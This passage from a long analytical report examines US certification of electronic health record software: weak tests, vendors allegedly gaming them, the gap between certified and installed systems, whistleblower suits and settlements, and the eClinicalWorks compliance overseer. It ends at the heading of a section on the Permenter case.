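The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the testers themselves in *The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology's Oversight* (2014). Between January and June 2012, auditors visited ONC and five of the six firms that could both test and certify under the temporary programme. The sixth had not certified anything. They also reviewed the test records of 30 products. They were checking the security of patients' data, not looking for vendors that cheated. They finished their visits before the 2014 Edition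 existed, so the audit does not cover the tests in the cases against vendors.

The five firms had followed the approved test procedures in full, but the procedures were so weak that a conscientious tester could have certified a product that was easy to break into. A product could pass after demonstrating a one-character password, and the procedures did not check whether the software logged the use of emergency access to open a record.

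Four of the five firms had not trained their testers in the security topics that the tests covered. One of the five met in rented offices and exchanged test data over a wireless network whose encryption attackers could easily break, and it did not know which type of encryption the network used. All five had passed their accreditors' audits, and ONC cited those audits as evidence that the testers had suitable training. But when the inspector general asked, ONC could not produce documents showing that the accreditors had required training in the relevant topics.

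The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that three of the five certifiers had no procedure for checking whether certified products still met the standards. The international standard for certifiers required such checks, but ONC officials said they had not enforced the requirement under the temporary programme. The other two certifiers did have a procedure, which suggests that some did more than ONC made them do. None of the five checked whether vendors were marketing a product for the operating system it had been tested on. A vendor could have had its software tested on Windows and sold it as certified for Android, which has different security weaknesses.

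ONC replied that the temporary programme was over, that certifiers now had to carry out surveillance, and that the 2014 Edition had stronger security tests. The inspector general was not satisfied, because the new criteria still did not address password length or complexity.

### The tester in the Viztek case

Wilson, the Viztek whistleblower, is the only whistleblower in these cases known to have accused the laboratory as well as the vendor. Her suit named InfoGard, which both tested and certified Viztek's product, as a defendant. She alleges that InfoGard either knew the software did not meet the criteria or recklessly disregarded the fact.

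By Wilson's account, the software often failed the same script five or six times in a row. InfoGard's tester allowed Viztek as many breaks as it wanted, or postponed the script to another day. After one break, the tester noticed that the version number on the screen had changed. She told the Viztek team to complete the testing on a single version and a single server, but still passed them on that part. At other times she noticed that the program's colours had changed, or that fixed items on the screen had moved. Wilson says the tester never went back to the scripts the software had already passed, and did nothing to prevent further switching.

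Wilson also believes that the tester reported the problems to her supervisor and that the supervisor told her to continue. This is the most damaging allegation against InfoGard as a company, but also the least well supported, because Wilson does not claim to have witnessed the conversation.

A vendor that discovers a bug during a test should be able to fix it and try again, but the laboratory then needs to repeat the earlier scripts on the repaired version, because a fix can break something else. According to Wilson, the NIST handbook for these laboratories required them to protect products under test from "modifications of any kind". If her account is accurate, InfoGard was ignoring an existing rule.

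Unlimited attempts would also undermine a better test. A product that handles 90 per cent of drug codes has a 19 per cent chance of passing a test of sixteen random codes. If the vendor can try six times, with new codes each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 71 per cent. A laboratory that records only the final pass discards its best evidence, which is how often the product failed beforehand.

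The claim against InfoGard never reached a judgment. The Department of Justice joined the suit against Konica Minolta and Viztek, according to Phillips & Cohen's *Konica Minolta settles electronic health records whistleblower case for $500,000* (2020), an announcement by Wilson's lawyers. InfoGard was not a party to the settlement, and the agreement records no payment by it. Wilson released all the defendants, including InfoGard, and agreed to a dismissal that would bar her from refiling the claims. The Department of Justice released only Viztek and Konica Minolta, so it kept the right to pursue InfoGard. Its decision to settle without InfoGard neither clears the company nor supports Wilson's allegations.

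Wilson's complaint does not suggest a motive. If her account is right, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the tester understood what the changed version number meant, and Shin had warned about version control on InfoGard's behalf more than a year before the Viztek test began. The commercial relationship is another obvious possible explanation, but one disputed case cannot show how depending on customers affects a laboratory's judgment.

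### When the firm under test pays the tester

The evidence from pollution control is much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to submit an environmental audit every year. A plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what the work should have cost at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

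Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, they assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

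Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and had put 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

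The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the lottery had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements, for example, would do little if plants could still rehire auditors with a reputation for leniency.

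Competition between certifiers, which ONC had counted on to lower their fees, can make matters worse. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied how competition affects the private garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and the garage could lose that driver's repair work too.

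The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A car's chance of passing was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles of the garage. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this increase means that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival. New garages, which had customers to win, responded more strongly than established ones.

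Garages were not located at random, so areas with many of them might differ in other ways from areas with few. Bennett and colleagues controlled for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. More persuasively, they found no such effect at garages that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which looser rules made it easier to erase a fault from the car's computer and pass before the fault reappeared. An extra competitor made almost no difference for newer cars.

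Enforcement had not eliminated the problem. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

In Volkswagen's emissions scandal, by contrast, the deception was built into the cars and did not need a lenient tester. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, the company installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Measurements from cars on the road were far more reliable than those from the laboratory. EHR vendors did not need such a device because they knew the test date and had read the script in advance.

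### What carries over to software

The exact figures from Gujarat and New York do not transfer. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and an EHR laboratory watching a demonstration does a different job from an auditor sampling waste water. But the basic relationship is the same, since an EHR vendor chose its laboratory, paid it, and could go elsewhere next time. There is also reason to doubt that accreditation and the threat of losing it were enough to keep the laboratories strict, because similar safeguards had failed in Gujarat.

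It is less certain that Drummond's testing was cut-price, as the Gujarat audits were. Drummond charged less than ONC had estimated, but that estimate came from another certifier and did not measure what the work cost. Drummond may simply have been more efficient.

Competition could have put weaker or stronger pressure on the EHR laboratories than on New York's garages. The laboratories set their own fees, so they could compete on price and service as well as leniency. But a laboratory that failed a vendor risked losing the business for all of that vendor's products, including every future edition, while a garage that failed a car risked only one driver's business. Remote testing also let any vendor use any laboratory. And InfoGard sold consulting, which gave it a further reason to keep customers happy, much as the garages wanted repair work.

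The finding about older cars may be the most useful one for software. Competition corrupted the test mainly where it was easy to manipulate. A tester who wants to please a customer can do so more easily when the procedure allows unlimited breaks and does not fix the version under test. Tightening those rules would have limited the harm from a compromised laboratory and made it easier for an honest one to catch a cheat.

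Changing who paid the laboratory would not have been enough. A tester with no stake in the result would still have passed eClinicalWorks if the test had used the sixteen published drugs. Repeat checks like Gujarat's would not have helped either if they had followed the same script, as the 2015 re-test of eClinicalWorks did. The engineers in Gujarat could take the same measurements as the auditors because they arrived unannounced and the plant had nothing prepared.

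## How often does certified software fail when nobody has cheated?

Certified software can work badly in a hospital even when the vendor was honest and the laboratory careful. Certification shows conformance, meaning that a required function exists and responds correctly to the test script. Patients depend on performance, meaning that the function works safely once a hospital has configured it and clinicians are using it on real data. For example, software conforms if it can warn a doctor about a patient's allergy, but it performs well only if the warning appears when the doctor orders the wrong drug and the doctor has not stopped reading such warnings because most of them are pointless.

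Nobody has calculated an overall failure rate for certified software. The best figures come from a medication-order test that hospitals have run on their installed systems since 2009. In 2018, those systems failed to flag about a third of the dangerous orders in the test.

### Usability tests with few rules

ONC did ask vendors for some evidence about how their products would work for clinicians. Vendors had to explain how their designs took users' needs into account and test certain functions with users. In 2015, Ratwani and three colleagues examined vendors' compliance with these rules in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* (Handley, Farlese and colleagues, 2025) cites the letter as evidence that many vendors had supplied incomplete or inaccurate information, or results that gave no real idea of how well a function worked. *Electronic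 Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that some products were certified although their vendors had not met certain requirements, which could happen without any cheating if the certifier accepted a thin report.

Even full compliance would have proved little. Under the 2015 Edition, a vendor had to test its product on at least ten people, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ways to Improve Electronic Health Record Safety* (2018). ONC recommended, but did not require, that these people resemble the product's real users. The vendor could write its own test scenarios or use a set from NIST that did not explicitly address every required function. Pew wrote the report with the American Medical Association and MedStar Health, which have both campaigned for tougher rules. MedStar is a Maryland hospital group, and much of the research on certified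 software comes from a centre that Ratwani directs there.

Usability also varies between hospitals that bought the same software. In *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018), Ratwani, Savage and colleagues gave six clinical scenarios to emergency doctors at four health systems, two using Epic's software and two using Cerner's. For certain tasks, completion times differed ninefold on average and click counts eightfold. When doctors prescribed a medicine with a gradually falling dose, the error rate ranged from 16.7 to 50 per cent. But only 12 to 15 doctors took part at each site, so the gap could be as small as two mistakes against six.

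### Fictitious patients in working hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care to make care safer, runs a much larger test of performance. A hospital downloads a set of fictitious patients, with their diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into the system its doctors use every day. A clinician then orders drugs for these patients and records how the system responds. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system flags or blocks. Almost all of these dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.

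Each hospital taking the Leapfrog test gets a slightly different set of questions from a larger pool, so it cannot prepare the answers as easily as a vendor could with ONC's published scripts. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on these or take more than six hours to finish the test. Fewer than 1 per cent are disqualified each year. But hospital staff report what they saw on the screen, so the test still relies on their honesty.

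*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9 per cent in 2009 to 65.6 per cent in 2018. Hospitals did best on simple checks. In 2018, their systems caught an average of 98.4 per cent of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2 per cent of orders for drugs unsafe given the patient's diagnosis.

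The improvement over time is hard to interpret, because 157 hospitals took the test in 2009 and 1,812 took it in 2018. Hospitals also volunteer for the test, and Classen and colleagues suspect that the volunteers care more about safety than other hospitals do. If so, the national average would be lower than the average among hospitals that took the test. A missed order also does not prove that the certifier made a mistake, since the function may have been present but switched off.

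The vendor's identity explained only 9.9 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding the hospital's size, ownership, location and similar characteristics raised that to 14.6 per cent. Average scores by vendor ranged from 53.4 to 67.4 per cent, so the choice of product mattered somewhat. But at least one hospital got a perfect score with each of the nine leading vendors, so the products were evidently capable of much more than most hospitals were getting from them.

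#### One product in 358 hospitals

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a product in the laboratory with the same product in use. It covers Medi-Span, a drug-safety database that hospitals plug into their EHR to generate warnings. Medi-Span alone, with its factory settings and every alert switched on, scored 94 per cent on a Leapfrog test. Among 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span between 2017 and 2019, the average score was 61.1 per cent in 2017 and 68.8 per cent in 2019. In 2018, individual hospitals scored from 24.2 to 100 per cent.

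| Type of dangerous order | Caught at factory settings | Average caught in hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsafe for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |
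| All orders tested | 94% | 65.7% |

Hospitals did better than the factory settings on orders to give a drug by the wrong route, such as a spinal injection of a drug meant for a vein. Some had removed the dangerous option from the ordering menu, so their doctors did not need a warning.

The 94 per cent is a generous benchmark. No hospital could comfortably run the product with every alert switched on, and Co and colleagues tested it outside any EHR. Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which makes Medi-Span, and the conclusion that hospitals' choices explain the gap suits the company. Co and colleagues also found that the EHR vendor explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores. That figure deserves little weight, because three-quarters of the hospitals used the same vendor, so there was little variety to measure.

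However, newer results support their conclusion. Co and colleagues report a preliminary analysis of the 2024 test, which covered groups of hospitals under common ownership. In one group of 17 hospitals, all with the same EHR and the same drug database, scores ranged from 69 to 93 per cent. In another group of 16, also with identical products, they ranged from 26 to 89 per cent, so a patient could not have used the product's certification to choose among those hospitals.

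To meet the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital has to catch at least 60 per cent of common, serious prescribing errors. Recent scores average about 75 per cent.

It is less clear how many injuries the missed orders cause. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which preventable drug injuries were 43 per cent less frequent for every five-point rise in a hospital's score. Taken literally, this means a hospital that improved from 60 to 75 per cent would avoid more than 80 per cent of such injuries. Alerts alone could not plausibly achieve that, so hospitals with high scores are probably safer in other ways too.

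### Why installed systems differ from certified ones

Hospitals have good reason to turn off warnings, since doctors who see too many start to ignore them all. A hospital using Medi-Span can choose how serious an interaction must be before a warning appears, how far a dose may exceed the recommended amount, and which classes of drug set off a warning about duplicate treatment. Any of these choices may be sensible, but the certifier sees none of them. A high score on the Leapfrog test does not always mean that a hospital has chosen well, either. Bates (2019), reporting on a project to develop the test, suggests that some hospitals may score highly because their systems warn doctors too often.

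Other warnings depend on what clinicians have recorded. Medi-Span can flag a drug that would harm a fetus, but only if the patient's record shows that she is pregnant, and most hospitals struggle to keep that entry up to date. The warning will appear when a testing laboratory supplies a complete record.

Software also changes after the test. Hospitals install upgrades, rearrange screens and train their staff well or badly, while the laboratory tests only the product the vendor presents. Ratwani described the result to Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, as a "reality gap" between the certified product and the installed one. Awkward screens may add to the problem. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared Leapfrog scores at 112 hospitals with ratings from 5,689 doctors who used the systems. Hospitals whose doctors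 found the software easier to use scored higher on safety, but only by about 1.1 percentage points for each point on a five-point scale. On average, only 18 per cent of the clinicians who received the survey answered it.

The certification criteria contribute to the gap because they list features but barely address results. Federal rules require a test of allergy checks, for example, but Pew Charitable Trusts objected that the rules do not focus on whether such checks operate safely. ONC could have required installed systems to catch a certain share of dangerous orders, but that would have made vendors answerable for their customers' decisions.

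One alternative is to certify the hospital's use of the software separately. *Development and Content Validation of a Self-Assessment Checklist for Electronic Medical Record Use Certification in Korea* (2026) describes a checklist for doing this. The stated reason is that many risks emerge only after installation.

### Defects in the products themselves

Some failures come from the software itself rather than from hospitals' choices. ONC's public register of certified products also records the faults that certifiers found during surveillance, and three researchers at MedStar and Georgetown University analysed these records for January 2016 to June 2019. Of the 697 products that certifiers had checked, 358 failed to meet a certification criterion and 275 had a fault that could have harmed a patient, according to MedStar Health's *MedStar Investigators Examine Patient Safety Issues from the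 EHR Surveillance Program*. One product dropped the decimal point from a dose, so that 2.5 milligrams became 25. Others gave vaccines the wrong codes or failed to import laboratory results properly.

The 275 products were 39.5 per cent of those checked but only about 4 per cent of all certified products. The first figure is too high as an estimate of how common such faults were, because certifiers mostly checked products that someone had complained about. The second is probably too low, because they did not check the great majority of products.

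Products that certifiers picked at random would give a fairer estimate, but there were very few. Of the 275 products with a fault that could have harmed a patient, certifiers checked 273 because of complaints or other reports. Those 273 made up 41.8 per cent of the products checked for such reasons, which implies that certifiers checked about 653 products after a report and only about 44 at random, assuming that no product was in both groups. Two of the 44, or slightly under 5 per cent, had such a fault, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 per cent. In 2017, ONC stopped requiring random checks so that certifiers could concentrate on complaints, which also ended the best chance of getting a more precise figure.

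The faulty products came from just nine vendors, so many of the 275 may be versions of the same software with the same fault. The researchers estimated that 786 hospitals and 37,365 individual clinicians might have used them, but could not tell whether any patient was harmed. An ONC spokesman replied that the findings showed surveillance was working, according to Health Data Management's *ONC data shows potential link between EHRs and patient harm*. He had a point, since certifiers had found and published every one of these faults, though usually only after someone else had noticed the problem.

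Vendors must now also test certified products in use, but Handley and colleagues found that none of eight large vendors reported its 2022 or 2023 results in a way that showed how well its software exchanged patients' records.

### What the programme achieved

The programme's clearest success was in getting hospitals to adopt electronic records. The share of eligible hospitals with an EHR grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the incentive payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), which describes research by Adler-Milstein and a colleague. Among hospitals that could not receive the payments, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The researchers credit the HITECH Act with the difference between the two increases, about 8 points a year, according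 to AJMC, a health care news outlet.

The subsidy seems to account for most of those 8 points, and certification for little. Ineligible hospitals could buy the same certified products, but few did so without the subsidy. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different kinds of hospital. Certification may have reassured some buyers, and it gave the government a way to define what it was paying for.

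Certification has a better claim to credit for the spread of common data formats, since a subsidy alone would have given rival vendors little reason to agree on one. But the early results were poor. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) found 615 errors and variations in 91 sample patient summaries from 21 software products, all supposedly in the standard format that the 2014 Edition required. The project's organisers wrote in SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs — What are they good for?* that no computer program could correctly and unambiguously read all the coded data in any given summary from a certified system, and that this would not have surprised the vendors who took part.

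Exchange of records has since become much more common. The share of hospitals reporting that they at least sometimes found, sent, received and integrated patients' information electronically rose from 23 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2023, according to ONC's *Raising the Bar on Interoperability*. "Sometimes" is a low standard, as ONC concedes in the post's subtitle, and many other things changed over those nine years.

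ONC researchers tried to isolate the effect of certification by comparing hospitals that had adopted software certified to the 2015 Edition with those that had not. They found a significant link between the exchange functions in a hospital's software and how much the hospital exchanged records. This is the most direct evidence for certification, but it comes from the office that runs the programme, and hospitals keen to exchange records may also have upgraded sooner.

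Electronic ordering probably also makes patients safer, even though it lets some dangerous orders through. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (2014) combined studies that compared electronic ordering with paper ordering. Preventable drug injuries were about half as common with electronic ordering (risk ratio 0.47, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Only six studies measured injuries, and most of the research compared hospitals before and after they switched, so other changes may account for some of the difference. The research also did not compare certified with uncertified software, so it supports subsidising electronic ordering more than certifying it.

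### How common was cheating?

Nobody knows how many products passed their tests dishonestly. Apathy and colleagues surveyed vendors' legal settlements since 2009, but their survey could include only cases that somebody reported and the government chose to pursue. Other vendors may have cheated without being reported, and some of the allegations that vendors settled might have failed at trial.

The surveillance records cannot be used to estimate how often certified software fails when nobody has cheated, because a certifier that finds a missing function has not established whether the vendor lied about it or made a mistake. A clean result doesn't prove the vendor was honest either, if the government's account of the 2015 eClinicalWorks re-test is right.

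Nobody has carried out the study needed to estimate the rate. ONC would have to choose certified products at random, re-test them without notice on data the vendors had never seen, and investigate each failure to find out whether the vendor had known about it. Even if 59 such re-tests found no cheating, and would have caught any that existed, ONC could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the cheating rate was no higher than 5 per cent.

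## How did the cheating come to light, and did the penalties work?

In most of the known cases, the first people to accuse a vendor in court had installed, used or helped to build its software. Prosecutors then obtained internal messages that suggested how products had passed their tests. The first settlement, with eClinicalWorks in 2017, put the company under an outside overseer for five years, so its later conduct is the best available evidence of whether the penalties worked. That evidence is discouraging, although much of it comes from the company's accusers and no court has found the company liable.

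### Who raised the alarm

Brendan Delaney, a former British police officer who had become an expert on EHRs, took a job with New York City in 2010. He was to help install eClinicalWorks's software at the Rikers Island jail, and he soon noticed scores of problems, according to KFF Health News. The software allegedly mixed up medications and lost nearly 2,000 laboratory orders there, Seven Days reported. Delaney took his concerns to senior city health officials and investigators, and says they were indifferent. He left the city's employment in 2011, according to his lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2017), and filed a whistleblower suit on 1 May 2015. (KFF Health News dates his claim to 2011, but the court papers give the later date.)

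Delaney had seen the software fail in use, but he may not have known how it passed its tests. According to the Department of Justice's summary, his complaint alleged that "bugs and problems" made the software ineligible for incentive payments. Neither that summary nor his lawyers' list of allegations mentions the sixteen drug codes that eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in for the test. Investigators probably discovered the codes themselves after Delaney prompted them to investigate.

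Owen Foster, a federal prosecutor in Vermont, knew almost nothing about electronic records when he began. He quickly gathered Better Business Bureau complaints, customers' posts about problems on an eClinicalWorks user board, and lawsuits from around the country. A certification body could have collected much of this material without legal powers.

Two nurses brought the NextGen suit that the government eventually joined, but they did not start the investigation. Elizabeth Ringold, a nurse practitioner, and Toby Markowitz, a registered nurse, used the company's software in South Carolina's prisons and sued in November 2018. By then, the Department of Justice had been investigating NextGen for more than a year. It sent the company a subpoena in December 2017, some months into an inquiry led from Vermont, according to a KFF Health News and Fortune investigation reprinted by MDedge.

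NextGen's customers had complained earlier. An Ohio hospital that had paid more than $1.5 million for the software sued for breach of contract, and a consultant said that as many as a dozen other hospitals seemed to have similar problems. NextGen disputed the claims, and the case ended in 2015 without findings. After the 2013 certification test, one NextGen employee had warned in a message quoted by the Department of Justice that if "clients elevate that to ONC our certification status is at risk".

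Greenway's case probably began with the investigators as well. Seven Days reported that officials in Vermont used technical knowledge from the eClinicalWorks case to identify similar problems at other companies. Greenway's 2019 settlement with the same US attorney's office fits that account but doesn't rule out a tip.

Wilson, the project manager who operated the computer during Viztek's test, is the only whistleblower in these cases known to have worked for the vendor. Employees at eClinicalWorks and NextGen wrote to one another about missing functions, but the people who sued those companies were outsiders who could see only what the software did in a jail or a clinic.

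Certification bodies sometimes found a missing function, as eClinicalWorks's certifier did with data export in spring 2015. The certifier was probably not acting on Delaney's suit, which was under seal and reached the court only that May. But when it re-tested the drug codes at about the same time, it still used the old script. Finding that the vendor's attestation was wrong about one criterion should have led it to test the others with fresh data.

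All of these routes were slow. The table shows how long each product's certificate had existed before the vendor settled.

| Product | Who sued | Certificate | Settlement | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, 2014 Edition | Technician who had worked at Rikers Island | July 2013 | May 2017 | Nearly 4 years |
| Viztek EXA EHR | The vendor's project manager | March 2016 | 2020 | About 4 years |
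| NextGen 5.8 | Two prison nurses | March 2013 | July 2023 | More than 10 years |
| eClinicalWorks version 11 | Three computer specialists | December 2017 | July 2026 | About 8½ years |

Medicare's incentive payments ended after 2016, so by the first settlement the government could only try to recover money it had already spent.

#### What the whistleblowers received

Delaney received about $30 million, or 19 per cent of the eClinicalWorks settlement. The two nurses received $5.58 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which was 18 per cent of NextGen's $31 million settlement. Rewards this large give people a strong reason to come forward and help them find lawyers willing to take a long case.

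But a whistleblower's reward depends on how much the government recovers, which depends on how many customers the vendor had. Wilson described the most elaborate cheating, but the government recovered only $500,000 in her case. A share like Delaney's would have paid her less than $100,000. A small vendor's employees therefore have much less financial reason to report cheating, however blatant. The False Claims Act also pays rewards only where government money is at stake.

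### Was $155 million a large penalty?

If each of the 39,480 eClinicalWorks users who had attested by November 2016 had collected the Medicare maximum of $43,720, the payments would have come to about $1.73 billion. The $155 million settlement would have been 9 per cent of that.

The $1.73 billion is an illustrative ceiling and does not measure the government's loss. Many clinicians would have collected less than the maximum, and some may have been paid through Medicaid, which had a higher limit. The count also starts in 2011, two years before eClinicalWorks obtained the certificate that the hard-coding allegation concerns, although the government alleged that the product also failed the earlier edition's requirements.

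The settlement works out to about $3,900 for each of the 39,480 clinicians, regardless of what they collected. If false certification led the government to pay the average clinician more than that, the settlement did not cover the government's loss, let alone the triple damages the law allows. It would have equaled triple damages only if the average loss was about $1,300 per clinician. Part of the money also settled the kickback claims.

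A settlement may fall short of the maximum for several reasons. The government avoided the risk of losing at trial, and eClinicalWorks might not have been able to pay billions of dollars. Without the alleged fraud, many of the clinicians might also have bought a competitor's certified product and collected the same incentives. Taxpayers would then have lost less than the total paid in incentives, even if that gave the company little defence in court.

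Whether a penalty deters a vendor depends on how much the vendor expects to gain by cheating. Suppose a vendor thinks it has an even chance of being caught and paying $3,900 per clinician. Its expected penalty is $1,950 per clinician, so cheating pays if it brings in more profit than that. The settlement papers do not give eClinicalWorks's profits, so they don't show whether the company gained more than it paid. Making three founders jointly liable may have deterred other executives more than the size of the settlement did.

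The later settlements cannot show whether the eClinicalWorks penalty deterred other vendors, because the vendors involved had no such precedent to consider when they sought certification. NextGen and Viztek took their tests before 2017, and Greenway allegedly cheated to obtain certification to the 2014 Edition.

eClinicalWorks denied the government's allegations in the settlement agreement. It told MedCity News (2017) that it had done nothing wrong and had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long lawsuit.

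The settlement also required eClinicalWorks to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software for free, and transfer their data to another vendor for free if they asked, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims*. The data transfers were valuable because the company had allegedly made it hard to export records, and customers who could not leave had little power to demand improvements.

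The health department's inspector general could have sought a more severe penalty, excluding the company from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes. According to the company's settlement agreement with the Department of Justice, the inspector general agreed not to do so in return for a five-year compliance contract, called a corporate integrity agreement. Exclusion could have disrupted thousands of practices that kept their patients' records in the software. A vendor with that many customers is hard to remove from the market, so the government had to rely on making it behave better.

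### The overseer

The integrity agreement took effect on 30 May 2017. It required eClinicalWorks to hire an independent software overseer, approved by the inspector general, to assess the product every six months and make sure it met the certification criteria. The company hired Quandary Peak Research, which had already assessed it during the settlement negotiations.

Most public information about the overseer's work comes from a June 2025 ruling in *Permenter v. eClinicalWorks*, a second whistleblower suit. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so it had to interpret disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

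Before the agreement, eClinicalWorks had no compliance officer and no written policies on certification, although it says it had staff and practices that did the same job. The overseer's first report, on 12 December 2017, described a team whose task was to pass certification tests "and little else". Because the company had done only the minimum testing needed for certification, the overseer could not tell whether the software met all the criteria. Yet eClinicalWorks had attested in November that its next product, version 11, fully conformed, and it received the certificate on 28 December.

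The overseer's reports went to the inspector general and eClinicalWorks, and there is no sign that the certifier waited for them. The judge also found no evidence that the company had told ONC or its certifier about security flaws that its employees and outside testers had pointed out.

#### Small fines and slow repairs

eClinicalWorks had to report risks to patients within 48 hours. In July 2018, the inspector general demanded a penalty because it had failed to do so, and the company paid $132,500, less than a thousandth of the 2017 settlement. By then the overseer had noted some progress, including additional tests of the certified functions, but it still considered the testing inadequate. In December 2018, it reported that the company was taking many months to correct even serious security problems it had known about for some time.

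The inspector general demanded another $2,717,500 in October 2019, alleging that eClinicalWorks had not set up proper oversight or responded adequately to the overseer's recommendations. The company negotiated and paid nothing, agreeing instead to create a patient safety board and hire directors for certification compliance and quality assurance. Those changes may have helped patients more than the fine would have, but the company also learned that it could bargain over a penalty.

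eClinicalWorks tried to influence the reports too. Its efforts to edit the fourth assessment delayed it, and in April 2020 the inspector general objected to the tone and content of the company's messages to the overseer. The inspector general told the overseer to stop sending the company drafts.

In July 2020, the overseer wrote that it was concerned the software was "unsafe" and unlikely to become reasonably safe before the agreement ended. It repeated the warning in a formal letter that August and again in January 2021, when the agreement had less than a year and a half left.

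#### From 1.6 per cent to 93 per cent

The overseer had also been passing on incorrect information. In July 2020 it reported, based on figures from eClinicalWorks's security managers, that one long-standing problem still affected only 1.6 per cent of the customers identified. It later found that the problem affected about 93 per cent. In January 2021 the overseer wrote that the company had "repeatedly reported inaccurate information" throughout the agreement, causing the overseer to mislead the inspector general and ONC, and had given no reasonable explanation for the difference between the two figures.

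Around ten anonymous reports alleged that someone had falsified or destroyed records. The overseer made a random spot check and concluded that security staff had falsified reports about third-party software for July, August and September 2020. It could not investigate every allegation properly because the security managers gave conflicting accounts.

The overseer had far better access than a testing laboratory, since the agreement entitled it to access the company's code and staff. But it still depended on the company for basic facts, and it discovered the false reports only when it began to check them itself.

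#### Replacing the overseer's team

While appealing the second penalty, eClinicalWorks asked the inspector general to dismiss Quandary Peak, accusing some members of its team of "ethnic bias". Quandary Peak denied this and refused to resign. The inspector general reviewed the allegations and rejected the request.

eClinicalWorks then pursued its claims against Quandary Peak directly. The two companies reached a confidential settlement under which Quandary Peak replaced key members of the team, including its leader. Quandary Peak also had to certify that it had not told the government about the settlement and would not do so unless asked. The judge remarked that it was unclear how the government would know to ask.

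The new leader testified that he had no training in software security. He could not say what JSP stood for. JSP files generate web pages on a server, and the plaintiffs had identified badly configured ones as one of the main security problems. The plaintiffs said the overseer's later reports were far less critical.

The milder reports are hard to trust because eClinicalWorks, the company under supervision, had changed the supervisor's team after the government refused to. But they do not prove that the new team was lenient. The software may have improved, since eClinicalWorks had been fixing problems and had agreed to hire more compliance staff. The bias complaint may also have been sincere, whatever the inspector general thought of it. Even by the plaintiffs' account, the last three reports were mixed, and the final one noted that some vulnerabilities remained.

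eClinicalWorks withdrew version 11 in June 2022, just after the integrity agreement expired, to resolve a separate review by ONC.

### The Permenter case

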